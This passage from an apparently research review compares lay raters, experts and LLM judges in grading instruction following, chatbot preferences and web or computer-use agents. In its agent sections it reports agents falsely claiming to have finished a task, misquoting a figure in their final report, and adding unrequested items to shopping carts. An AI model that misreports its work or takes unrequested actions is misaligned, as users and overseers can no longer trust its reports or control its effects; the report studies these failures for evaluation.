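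Jang and colleagues' results suggest which kinds of criteria cause disagreement. Their four annotators each graded some of 128 runs by one agent, and an LLM judge graded the same runs. The judge and the annotators agreed on 86% of 1,094 criteria. They agreed on all 29 criteria about taps and swipes, but with so few criteria, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 10%. They disagreed on 11.5% of criteria about opening an app and on 15% to 16% of those that depended on meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

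Each annotator's kappa with the judge was between 0.67 and 0.72 on criteria, but between 0.64 and 0.92 on whole tasks. Jang and colleagues suggest that people are more consistent when they judge one criterion at a time. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each annotator graded hundreds of criteria but only 26 to 47 tasks, and a kappa based on so few tasks varies a lot by chance.

The judge's agreement with the annotators depended more clearly on how much of the run it saw. When it judged screenshots one at a time instead of the full run, its kappa with the annotators on the same criteria fell from 0.69 to 0.51. It became too lenient because it counted a criterion as met if any single screenshot seemed to meet it.

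Even if raters agreed on every criterion, it would still be unclear how to combine their verdicts into an overall score. Three experts gave 72 of Huang and colleagues' research reports overall marks from 1 to 10. The share of criteria met, which is the same kind of count as InFoBench's ratio, had a rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' marks. A score that also considered how the topics in the criteria were related reached 0.833. Huang and colleagues designed the second score and tested it on reports about only 12 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But experts evidently don't treat all requirements as equally important, and a lay rater who only marks each one as met or unmet can't indicate which matter more.

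### Experts write, others check

An expert needs to write each criterion only once, and cheaper raters can then apply it to every response. Gandhi and Strubell describe the general approach of splitting a task into parts and giving each part to the cheapest annotator who can do it adequately, which saves experts for the most demanding parts. Their evidence comes from marking up text, not from judging whether instructions were followed. In one experiment, annotators who only had to find the references to people and things in a document worked almost twice as fast as those who also had to link references to the same person or thing.

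They also warn that splitting can go too far, because each extra part may require someone to read the same material again. They did not test this experimentally, but the risk is clear in Huang and colleagues' rubrics, which average about 306 criteria per research question. No human rater could keep them all in mind during one reading of a report.

The instructions that Qin and colleagues gave their crowdworkers include a good example of how the work might be divided. A user asks for five adjectives, at least three of them from Latin, and a model returns "precious", "delightful", "playful", "flower" and "vivacious". Anyone can count five words, and most English speakers can see that "flower" isn't an adjective. Checking whether at least three of the words come from Latin takes a dictionary, and the rater must still decide whether to count "delightful", which has a Latin root that reached English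 through French and then gained an English ending.

Lay raters can reasonably check counts, lengths, required phrases, headings and the order of sections, because these checks mostly require care rather than knowledge. A computer program can often do them better, and Wen and colleagues used programs wherever instructions came with them. Language models were less dependable than programs in 2023, when GPT-4 accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters. It is harder to decide who should judge tone and audience. A lay rater may be the best judge of whether a leaflet is clear to the public but a poor judge of whether a contract uses suitable legal language.

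Assessing factual accuracy, completeness and professional judgment usually still takes expertise, but an expert can write some of that expertise into the criterion. Mehta and colleagues recommend including the correct answer in any factual criterion, so that the checker doesn't have to recall it. For example, if "Does the response give the correct boiling point of ethanol?" is changed to "Does the response give the boiling point of ethanol as about 78°C?", the checker no longer needs to know any chemistry and only has to read the response.

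An expert's answer key works best when a correct answer can take few forms. If the key gives a boiling point as 78°C, a lay rater might fail a response that gives it as 351 kelvin, which is also right. For an open question, such as whether a treatment plan suits a patient, an expert can't list every acceptable answer in advance. InFoBench's form has an "unknown" button, and the criteria that lay raters mark this way could be sent to a specialist instead of being dropped. How much that would save depends on whether lay raters recognize when they can't judge a criterion, which Qin and colleagues did not measure. They also reported the crowd's accuracy by difficulty rather than by type of requirement, so their results can't confirm which kinds of criteria lay raters can judge reliably.

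Mehta and colleagues have the strongest evidence that expert-written criteria are useful, but they work for Surge AI, which sells human annotation and benefits if developers believe this. They trained a small language model on about 900 requests, using the share of criteria met as its reward. On requests it had not seen, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two instruction-following tests built by other groups, which makes it less likely that it had just learned the habits of Surge AI's rubric writers.

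The result comes from a single training run and doesn't isolate the value of expertise. Isolating it would require training the same model on the same requests with criteria written by lay people. Mehta and colleagues cite separate research that held the judge fixed and found accuracy about 27 points higher with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. That research compared people with models, so it doesn't show how much the people's expertise mattered.

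### When the rubric is wrong

Mehta and colleagues warn against literal criteria. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish in a message that also fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. If the rubric's author takes "improve my Spanish" at face value, a list of beginner's vocabulary will score well. Lay raters and experts might agree perfectly that the response contains such a list, but the user would have no use for it. The disagreement over what the user wanted arose when the author wrote the rubric, so the agreement statistic can't detect it.

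Instructions often leave such things unsaid. When raters give an overall score, each fills the gaps privately and the differences show up as disagreement, whereas a rubric's author fills them for everyone. Mehta and colleagues try to limit the effect of one author's assumptions by having authors restate the user's intent before writing any criteria. A second expert then reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disputes. They don't report how often the experts disagreed, which would be the most useful number for judging whether expertise leads different people to the same requirements.

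Criterion writers also test each criterion on an LLM judge. The writer grades a response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case a poem had to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The writer changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the judge's verdict then matched the writer's. This procedure is good at finding unclear wording, but it can't show that the writer understood the user, because the writer supplies both the criterion and the correct verdict.

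A rater can also misjudge a criterion by reading it apart from the rest of the instruction. One InFoBench instruction is to write an eviction notice to a tenant named John Smith, and one criterion is whether the notice includes his name. A model repeated the instruction, including the name, without writing a notice. GPT-4 answered yes, but the correct answer was no because there was no notice. A lay rater working quickly through a list could easily make the same mistake.

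Other criteria cover things the user never requested. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, agents see only a broad research question, while the hidden criteria come from links between Wikipedia articles. In a case about the history of dungeon-exploration games, one criterion concerned the use of preset numbers to generate large game worlds, which Huang and colleagues describe as an optional technical extension. A rater who marks this criterion "not met" is right about the report, but that hardly shows that the agent failed to follow its instruction.

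Such faults matter more when a response has to meet every criterion to pass, as in Mehta and colleagues' headline scores. Their requests have a median of 19 criteria, and one mistaken criterion is enough to fail every good response to a request. Small rating errors also add up, so a rater who wrongly fails 2% of met criteria would reject a flawless response to a 19-criterion request about a third of the time.

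Evaluators can check a rubric by also asking raters whether the response did what the user wanted overall. If the two verdicts often disagree, the rubric needs another look. Jang and colleagues collected both kinds of verdict. For their LLM judge, the share of runs that met every criterion stayed within about two percentage points of the share it called successful overall. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the judge gave both verdicts in the same answer and could see the rubric. A rater who hasn't seen the criteria would be a better check.

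## Lay and expert preferences in chatbot training data

People who label chatbot answers for training often give only a preference, without a rubric, so nobody can tell afterwards which requirements they had in mind. Comparing lay and expert preferences requires a dataset in which both groups labelled the same pairs of answers, and few exist. The main one is MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as 10,461 comparisons of answers to 5,323 prompts, with labels from 227 people. Two crowdworkers and two experts with relevant graduate degrees judged each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that all four worked independently.

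Each rater judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave an overall preference, which could be a tie. The overall preference combines compliance with other qualities, so a rater can still prefer an answer that breaks the instruction.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, compared overall choices with separate ratings in 2,707 cases where the separate ratings put one answer ahead on at least one quality and behind on none. Raters went against their own separate ratings in 0.6% of these cases and against the average of the other three raters' ratings in 28.8%. The same answer leads in these cases however much weight a rater gives to truthfulness or helpfulness, so much of the disagreement in MultiPref must arise earlier, when people decide which answer is more helpful or more truthful. The 0.6% may understate how often raters are inconsistent,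 because a rater who already has a favourite can fill in the separate ratings to match. Pan and colleagues did not separate crowdworkers from experts.

Disagreement is common in other preference data too. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of answers, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them having more than a slight preference, in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.389 and 0.268 respectively. HelpSteer2 can't show whether expertise matters, because its original release gave only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues, who later published the individual scores, don't describe separate lay and expert groups.

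### Crowd against experts on the same answers

Jha used MultiPref to ask how often lay raters and experts reach different verdicts. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, which left no expert majority to compare with the crowd's. That disagreement also contradicts MultiPref's assumption that raters within each group do not vary.

Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. To include the rest of the dataset, a researcher needs a rule for settling split pairs, and the choice of rule changes the result a great deal:

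| How to settle a split pair | Labels differ | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item unless both pairs are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Choose answer B if either rater did, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose answer A if either rater did, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Choose answer A if either rater did, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

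Suppose both experts choose B and the crowdworkers split between A and B. If a split counts as a tie, there is no reversal. If splits are labelled A, the crowd's label becomes A and the winner reverses. If splits are labelled B, the two groups agree. Labels in MultiPref favour B by 1.78 to 1, so when a rule labels one group's split votes A, the other group's label is often B.

The 2.5% and the 9.2% describe the same roughly 265 comparisons, in which both crowdworkers preferred one response and both experts preferred the other. The 2.5% is their share of the whole dataset, and the 9.2% is their share of the comparisons on which each group was unanimous. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items are probably easier than the others. That may be true of the groups' underlying preferences, but when a group's two raters split, there is little group preference to measure.

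### How much of this is noise?

Jha's comparison does not isolate expertise. If two experts disagree half the time, then two pairs of experts would also disagree fairly often, and so would two pairs of crowdworkers. A simple calculation gives a sense of how often. Suppose all four raters hold the same standard. Each gives the right label (A, B or tie) two-thirds of the time and each of the wrong labels one-sixth of the time. Two such raters agree on

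$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = 50\%$$

of items, which matches the experts in MultiPref. The rest follows from that one assumption:

| | Noise alone | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs unanimous | 25% | 27.6% |
| Labels differ on those items | 20% | 23.6% |
| Winner reverses on those items | at most 10% | 9.2% |

So four raters with identical standards would produce nearly the same figures. The calculation is crude because it treats every item as equally hard. If raters always agreed on a quarter of the items and guessed on the rest, the 20% would drop to 17%. A real difference between crowdworkers and experts could therefore account for perhaps three to seven points.

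It also assumes that crowdworkers are as consistent as experts. Jha doesn't report how often two crowdworkers disagree, but the other results allow a rough lower limit. Experts were unanimous on 49.9% of items, and both pairs were unanimous on 27.6%. If unanimity in one pair were unrelated to unanimity in the other, crowdworkers would be unanimous on about 55% of items. Both pairs are probably more likely to be unanimous on easy items, which would put the true figure lower. Crowdworkers therefore seem to disagree with each other on at least 45% of items.

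A swap test would be much more informative, but Jha doesn't report one. The simplest version only requires counting the items with two votes for one label and two for another. On a third of such items, chance alone would put both lay raters on one label and both experts on the other. Jha's figures imply that this happened on about 680 items. If expertise made no difference, there should be about 1,360 more on which the lay raters split between the two labels and so did the experts. A much smaller number would be good evidence that the groups differ.

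Jha's second dataset comes closer to providing a baseline, though Jha presents it as another example of the same pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected about 3,000 human votes comparing answers from six models. The 58 voters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered experts because they were more skilled than average crowdworkers. The researchers also voted on some of the same comparisons. Jha found 246 comparisons on which neither group was internally divided. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

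No lay raters took part in that comparison. The authors knew the benchmark and the systems well, and the recruits were educated people without that knowledge. Yet these two expert groups reversed each other about as often as crowdworkers and experts did in MultiPref. The MT-Bench researchers also found that, counting ties, pairs of their human raters agreed 63% of the time on the first part of a question and 67% on the second, so they disagreed 33% to 37% of the time. The authors and recruits disagreed 30.5% of the time, which is no higher. The comparison is loose, because 84% of the shared items passed Jha's unanimity test, which suggests that many had only one vote per group and couldn't fail it. Still, these figures can be explained without assuming that the two groups had different standards.

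### Rankings of models

Developers often use preference labels to rank models, and the choice of raters usually made no difference to the ranking. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, and the order was the same with crowd labels as with expert labels. It also stayed the same under three of the four rules for settling split pairs, but four models changed rank under the rule that puts A first and a tie second. MT-Bench's six models also kept their order when Jha switched from the authors' votes to the recruits'.

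A ranking can stay the same under crowd labels as under expert labels because individual disagreements cancel out, or because the models' win rates are too far apart for them to change places. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between their win rates. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

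Jha used these numbers to estimate what would happen in a longer ranking. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would then have about a 20% chance of swapping. There are nine such pairs, so the chance that at least one model moves is

$$1 - (1 - 0.195)^9 \approx 0.86$$

For six evenly spaced models, the gap is 4.0 points and the chance is 0.28. For twenty models, it is almost 1.

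The reasoning is broadly sound, but the 0.86 figure is less certain than it looks. Jha trusts the formula because repeatedly resampling the real comparisons also gave a 28% chance of a change among the six models. However, the real models are not evenly spaced. Two of them are only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculated a 38% chance that this pair alone would swap. The chance that at least one pair swaps can't be lower than that. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%, so its match with the resampling result seems to be a coincidence. A crowded ranking will certainly be more fragile than a sparse one, but the exact probability is uncertain.

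The shifts in win rate are also the best sign in Jha's results that crowdworkers and experts differ by more than noise. If the models appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,500 comparisons. Random disagreement at the rate Jha found would then move a win rate by about one point, roughly half the observed shift. But MultiPref's raters labelled 184 comparisons each on average, so a few raters who labelled many comparisons and preferred one model's style could account for the rest. To rule that out, a researcher would have to randomly reassign the crowdworker and expert tags among raters, keeping each rater's judgments together, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with safety ratings.

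### Researchers and the labellers they hired

Before anyone compared crowdworkers with subject experts, the researchers who developed RLHF worried that hired labellers might not share their preferences. Agreement was low at first. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers from Scale AI received written instructions and about 100 worked examples, but they agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Labellers chose among four texts, so guessing would have given 25%. The researchers noted that even people with a similar understanding of the task disagreed a good deal.

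For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained their labellers more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions and commenting on their work. Labellers now chose between two summaries, so random guessing would produce 50% agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). On the larger set of comparisons used for training, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72%.

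By this measure, hired labellers and researchers were interchangeable, since the two groups disagreed with each other no more than they disagreed among themselves. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if voting cancelled out individual slips. But the labellers had been coached too heavily to count as ordinary lay raters. The researchers were experts only in the sense that they knew what they wanted from a summary, and they had no special knowledge of the subjects.

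Other researchers selected labellers before training them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data had passed a screening test that partly measured their agreement with the researchers. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired from the same suppliers without the test. Screening evidently isn't needed for that level of agreement, although the two groups may have judged different material. But if researchers hire people who agree with them, the resulting labels can't show what an unselected user would prefer.

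### When the answers contain planted errors

Most preference data doesn't include correct answers, so it can't show who is right when lay raters and experts disagree. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting errors in the answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions that should need no special expertise, varying the length, the quality of the English and the number of false statements. For example, one of the bad answers about coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

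377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty experts, defined as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of those pairs under the same instructions. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, in which every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points when raters prefer it.

| Kind of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
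| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Crowdworkers rated long correct answers 66 points above long false ones, which means the correct answer would win about 59% of the time. Experts rated them 270 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 83%. Crowdworkers also rated long answers full of errors above short correct ones, while experts did the reverse.

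Noise can't easily explain that last result. Careless clicking would pull all the crowd's ratings towards 1000 but wouldn't put false answers above true ones. Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons, so a 55-point lead is unlikely to be luck. Crowdworkers seem to have rewarded length and given little weight to truth. When Wu and Aji asked them about accuracy alone, the workers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963).

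It is less clear that expertise explains the difference between the groups. Doubting the advice about coffee doesn't take expert knowledge. The experts may simply have read more carefully, since they spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd raters only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Kappa between the groups was 0.08, close to chance, but Wu and Aji don't report how well the experts agreed with each other. The expert ratings are also much less precise, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons.

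### Newer studies with both groups

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures disagreement between non-experts and experts against a proper baseline, the disagreement among the non-experts themselves, though its raters classified texts and did not judge chatbot answers. Attentive non-experts reclassified texts that experts had classified in three earlier studies. In all three, the non-experts disagreed with the original experts no more than they disagreed with one another. In one study, they agreed with the experts more often than with one another.

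The same researchers also compared subject experts, non-experts, crowdworkers and language models on texts of varying difficulty. On texts where the models mostly agreed, experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. On texts where the models disagreed, expert agreement fell to 60%, and non-expert agreement fell by a similar amount. Hard items, like careless raters, can therefore create a false gap between lay people and experts.

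The closest equivalent for chatbots is *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 answered posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Two experts from a university counselling programme rated 60 of the answers, and 94 members of the public rated the same answers and some others, with about three ratings for each. Both groups looked for whether an answer soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of events and of who was to blame.

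| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Between two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Chi and colleagues emphasise endorsement, which a majority of lay raters noticed in only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts marked. They call this a blind spot in evaluations that rely on what users like.

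However, the lay raters may have missed those 12 instances of endorsement because the task was hard and they were erratic, rather than because they had a different idea of endorsement. Wong and colleagues' correction for noise can be adapted to averages, which are more reliable than single ratings. If single raters agree at *r*, averages of *k* raters should agree at about *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With three lay raters and two experts, the corrected agreement between the groups is 0.78 for soothing, 0.79 for reframing and 1.19 for endorsement. A value above 1 can only come from sampling error, which is large here, since the experts' 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, lay raters and experts agreed about endorsement as closely as their own inconsistency allowed. The results for soothing and reframing show more sign of a real difference.

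In a study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters found answers written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, even though the friend-style answers endorsed more. The study did not report the experts' views on helpfulness, so it's unknown whether the experts would have preferred the therapist's style.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) reports expert and lay ratings of chatbot advice for people whose partners spy on them or harass them through technology. Researchers with expertise in the field found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, which does nothing about the spyware. The researchers then asked 114 survivors of such abuse a different question,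 how easily they could act on the advice. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that the experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. People can follow bad advice as easily as good advice, so both groups may have been right. But a developer who collects only users' ratings for training would have no sign that the advice was wrong.

Lay people and professionals can also prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated chatbot answers above answers written by human therapists. The therapists were still reluctant to recommend chatbots for anything beyond general information, which suggests that an expert can prefer a system's answer without trusting the system.

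### Do LLM judges side with the crowd?

Developers usually justify the use of an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether it matters which people. Three models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons with the answers in both orders. On comparisons where a judge reached the same verdict in both orders, its agreement with each group was as follows:

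| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

Jha's main method, chosen in advance, includes comparisons where the judge changed its verdict, and it gives a smaller lean of 2.2 to 4.3 points. For two of the three judges, that result was compatible with no lean. All three judges were also unstable, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed.

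Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but couldn't test this. Another possible explanation is that the crowd's labels are more consistent than the experts', which would make them easier for any judge to match. Ties could also lower the judges' agreement with experts, regardless of which answers the judges favor, if experts call more ties than crowdworkers and the judges call few.

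Other evidence on the question is mixed. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets. On tasks with graded scores, every model's ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. But the experts and non-experts had rated different datasets, and the experts may have had harder tasks. In Wu and Aji's study, where both groups saw the same answers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each group at close to chance level. GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with the crowd and 0.09 with the experts, and Claude-1's was 0.10 with the crowd and 0.14 with the experts.

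Chi and colleagues found the opposite of Jha. Their two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average and only 0.30 to 0.42 with the lay average. Part of that gap comes from noise in the lay ratings. After the same kind of correction as before, the judges are still closer to the experts on soothing and reframing, but about equally close to both groups on endorsement. Chi's judges used a detailed rubric based on psychological theory, while Jha's had only a five-point preference scale, so a judge's instructions may affect which group it agrees with at least as much as its training does.

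## Agents that use websites and computers

Raters can read a chatbot's whole answer, but they must work out what an agent did before they can judge it. They usually have the instruction, a screenshot of each step, a log of clicks and keystrokes, and the agent's final message reporting its result. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) also showed raters the agent's written reasoning and let them open the website when screenshots weren't enough. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that call software tools, three experts had a list of the changes each run made to a database, which would include an unrequested order even if no screenshot captured it.

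An agent's final message is the quickest part of a run to read, but it can be wrong. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performed. It reported a 6.2% improvement, but the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%. The rest of the run looks fine, so to catch the error a rater has to find the screenshot of the abstract and compare the two numbers.

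Errors can also stay hidden for many steps. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failed runs by six agents and found that the median error became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. In one run, a user asked for his usual Sweetgreen order. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, but the mistake became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Agents that work through typed commands may also leave almost no screenshots.

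Language models also have trouble judging raw screenshots. In *EVIDENT* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human labels 58% to 72% of the time when it read raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% of the time when a separate step had first extracted the evidence from them.

### Process and outcome

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a particular lamp to a shopping cart. The agent finds the lamp, but the site requires a login that the user never supplied, so the agent reports the problem and stops. The agent made no mistake, even though the cart is still empty.

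Rosset and colleagues ask for two judgments of such a run. The *outcome judgment* is whether the agent reached the user's goal, which it did not do here. The *process judgment* is how well the agent carried out the steps within its control, and here it gets full marks. An agent loses process points for choosing the wrong product or giving up after one failed attempt, but not for a sold-out product or a closed business.

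The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available on the rubric, leaving out criteria that turn out not to apply. An agent should lose points only once for each mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure because the user got the wrong answer.

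| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall blocks the agent, which reports it and stops | Pass | Fail |
| The agent gets past an obstacle by using another source and delivers the right result | Pass | Pass |
| The agent stops before paying because it lacks permission to pay | Pass | Pass |
| The agent chooses the wrong product | Loses points | Fail |
| The agent buys something extra that the user didn't request | Loses points | Fail |

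Lay raters and trained ones could easily disagree because of the payment rule. One instruction was to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and "then buy it on Amazon". Under the rubric, the agent should go up to the point of purchase but not beyond it. An annotator who knows the rule would pass an agent that stopped at the checkout, while an ordinary user might fail it for not buying the face wash.

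### What a reasonable user would accept

Outcome judgments follow the "reasonable user" standard described at the start of this report, which allows an agent to book on OpenTable even if the user named Resy. Rosset and colleagues based this standard on their own beliefs about what most users would forgive, not on a survey of users. Applying it involves several choices that a pass or fail grade doesn't show.

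The researchers' list of agent errors includes switching sources without telling the user, so an agent that silently books on OpenTable instead of the requested site could pass on outcome and still have an error recorded. A rater who cares about being told of the change may give a different verdict from one who cares only about getting the table.

*Small inaccuracies* require a similar choice. A rounded price is acceptable, and reporting 2.8% as 6.2% is not, but many cases fall in between. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent can leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City when a user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is being held. The omission would matter to someone planning to attend there, but a rater who doesn't know about the second venue might not notice it. Subject knowledge could therefore change the verdict even if everyone accepted the same standard.

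Rosset and colleagues treat *unrequested side effects* more strictly, and almost always count them as a failure of the outcome. In one run, the user wanted only a comparison of two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the cart. Lù and colleagues ask raters about side effects and success in separate questions. If an agent buys the requested product along with several irrelevant ones, their raters can mark the run as a success and flag the extra purchases, whereas the same run fails under Rosset and colleagues' rules.

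### Two groups, two sets of runs

Rosset and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, published their labels as *CUAVerifierBench*. It tests *verifiers*, automatic systems that judge an agent's run. Their verifier, the *Universal Verifier*, uses a language model to write a rubric, find the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and score the run.

In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled 106 runs by the same agent on a different set of tasks, usually with two annotators per run. Rosset and colleagues say little about the outside annotators' backgrounds beyond their ten practice runs, so it is unclear how similar they were to lay raters.

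The outside annotators judged each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. Their agreement with each other was as follows:

| Judgment | Raw agreement before | Kappa before | Raw agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process, as pass or fail | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Process, as a score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 | not collected | not collected |

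Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. That seems plausible, although the 0.8 cutoff contributes to the lowest figure. Two annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pair could broadly agree about a run and still give it scores on opposite sides of the cutoff.

On outcome, raw agreement rose but kappa fell, because success verdicts became rarer and that raised the agreement expected by chance. Kappa and raw agreement together imply that the share of success verdicts dropped from roughly 39% to 25%.

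The in-house experts and outside annotators labelled different runs, so we can compare them only roughly and indirectly, through the Universal Verifier, which judged both sets. It failed 32% of the runs that the experts had passed and 62% of those that the annotators had passed at first. The annotators might have been more lenient, but the difference in tasks could also matter. The verifier was also bound to fit the in-house labels better, because Rosset and colleagues developed it by repeatedly testing it against them.

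The same problem weakens their claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the outside annotators is based on the labels they gave after seeing its verdict. With the annotators' original labels, the kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

### Missed evidence or deference?

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6% of the total), 31 of them from success to failure. If about 39% of the original verdicts were successes, the annotators reversed roughly two in five of those successes.

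Annotators who changed their verdicts may have missed evidence the first time. One annotator described a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator trusted the result. The verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the list. Anyone can check that claim against the screenshot, so changing the verdict was reasonable.

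The annotators may also have deferred to the verifier. They saw its verdict as well as its reasons, and only one of the 34 changes went against it. This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because the verifier was much stricter than the annotators. Its published error rates imply that it had failed about 18 runs that the annotators had passed in their combined labels, and passed only about 4 that they had failed, so they had few opportunities to change a verdict from failure to success.

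The two annotators cannot both have always followed the verifier, because they would then have agreed on every run. They still disagreed on the outcome of 18 out of 103. The verifier had also marked as failures about a third of the runs that their final labels counted as successes. They may still have deferred to it on some runs, especially when an annotator was unsure.

The annotator's other examples suggest that some changes came from learning a stricter standard. In one run, the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator initially gave credit for finding the list, but later took more care to separate finding information from delivering it. In another run, the agent listed services at UPS locations, but no screenshot confirmed those services. The annotator initially accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services. In both cases,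 the verifier's explanation may have changed both what the annotator noticed and what they required.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasoning, to measure deference, and having others judge the run again without seeing any verdict, to measure the effect of a second look. Rosset and colleagues ran neither test, and their detailed account of why verdicts changed comes from one person.

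### Experts who reject other experts' verdicts

Lù and colleagues collected labels for 1,302 runs from six experts who do research on web agents. Only one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks had a second annotator. On those runs, annotators agreed on whether the agent succeeded 89.3% of the time, before correcting for chance. About 27% of all the runs were labelled successful. If that rate also held for the double-labelled runs, chance agreement would be 60% and kappa about 0.73.

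That is higher than the outside annotators' 0.57, but the tasks and guidelines were different, so expertise may not be the reason. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students who judged phone agents agreed 88.4% of the time. Successes and failures were almost equally common, so kappa is about 0.77.

An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-checked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to open the listing whose picture was "a desktop screenshot", but it chose a mattress listing with a screenshot from a phone.

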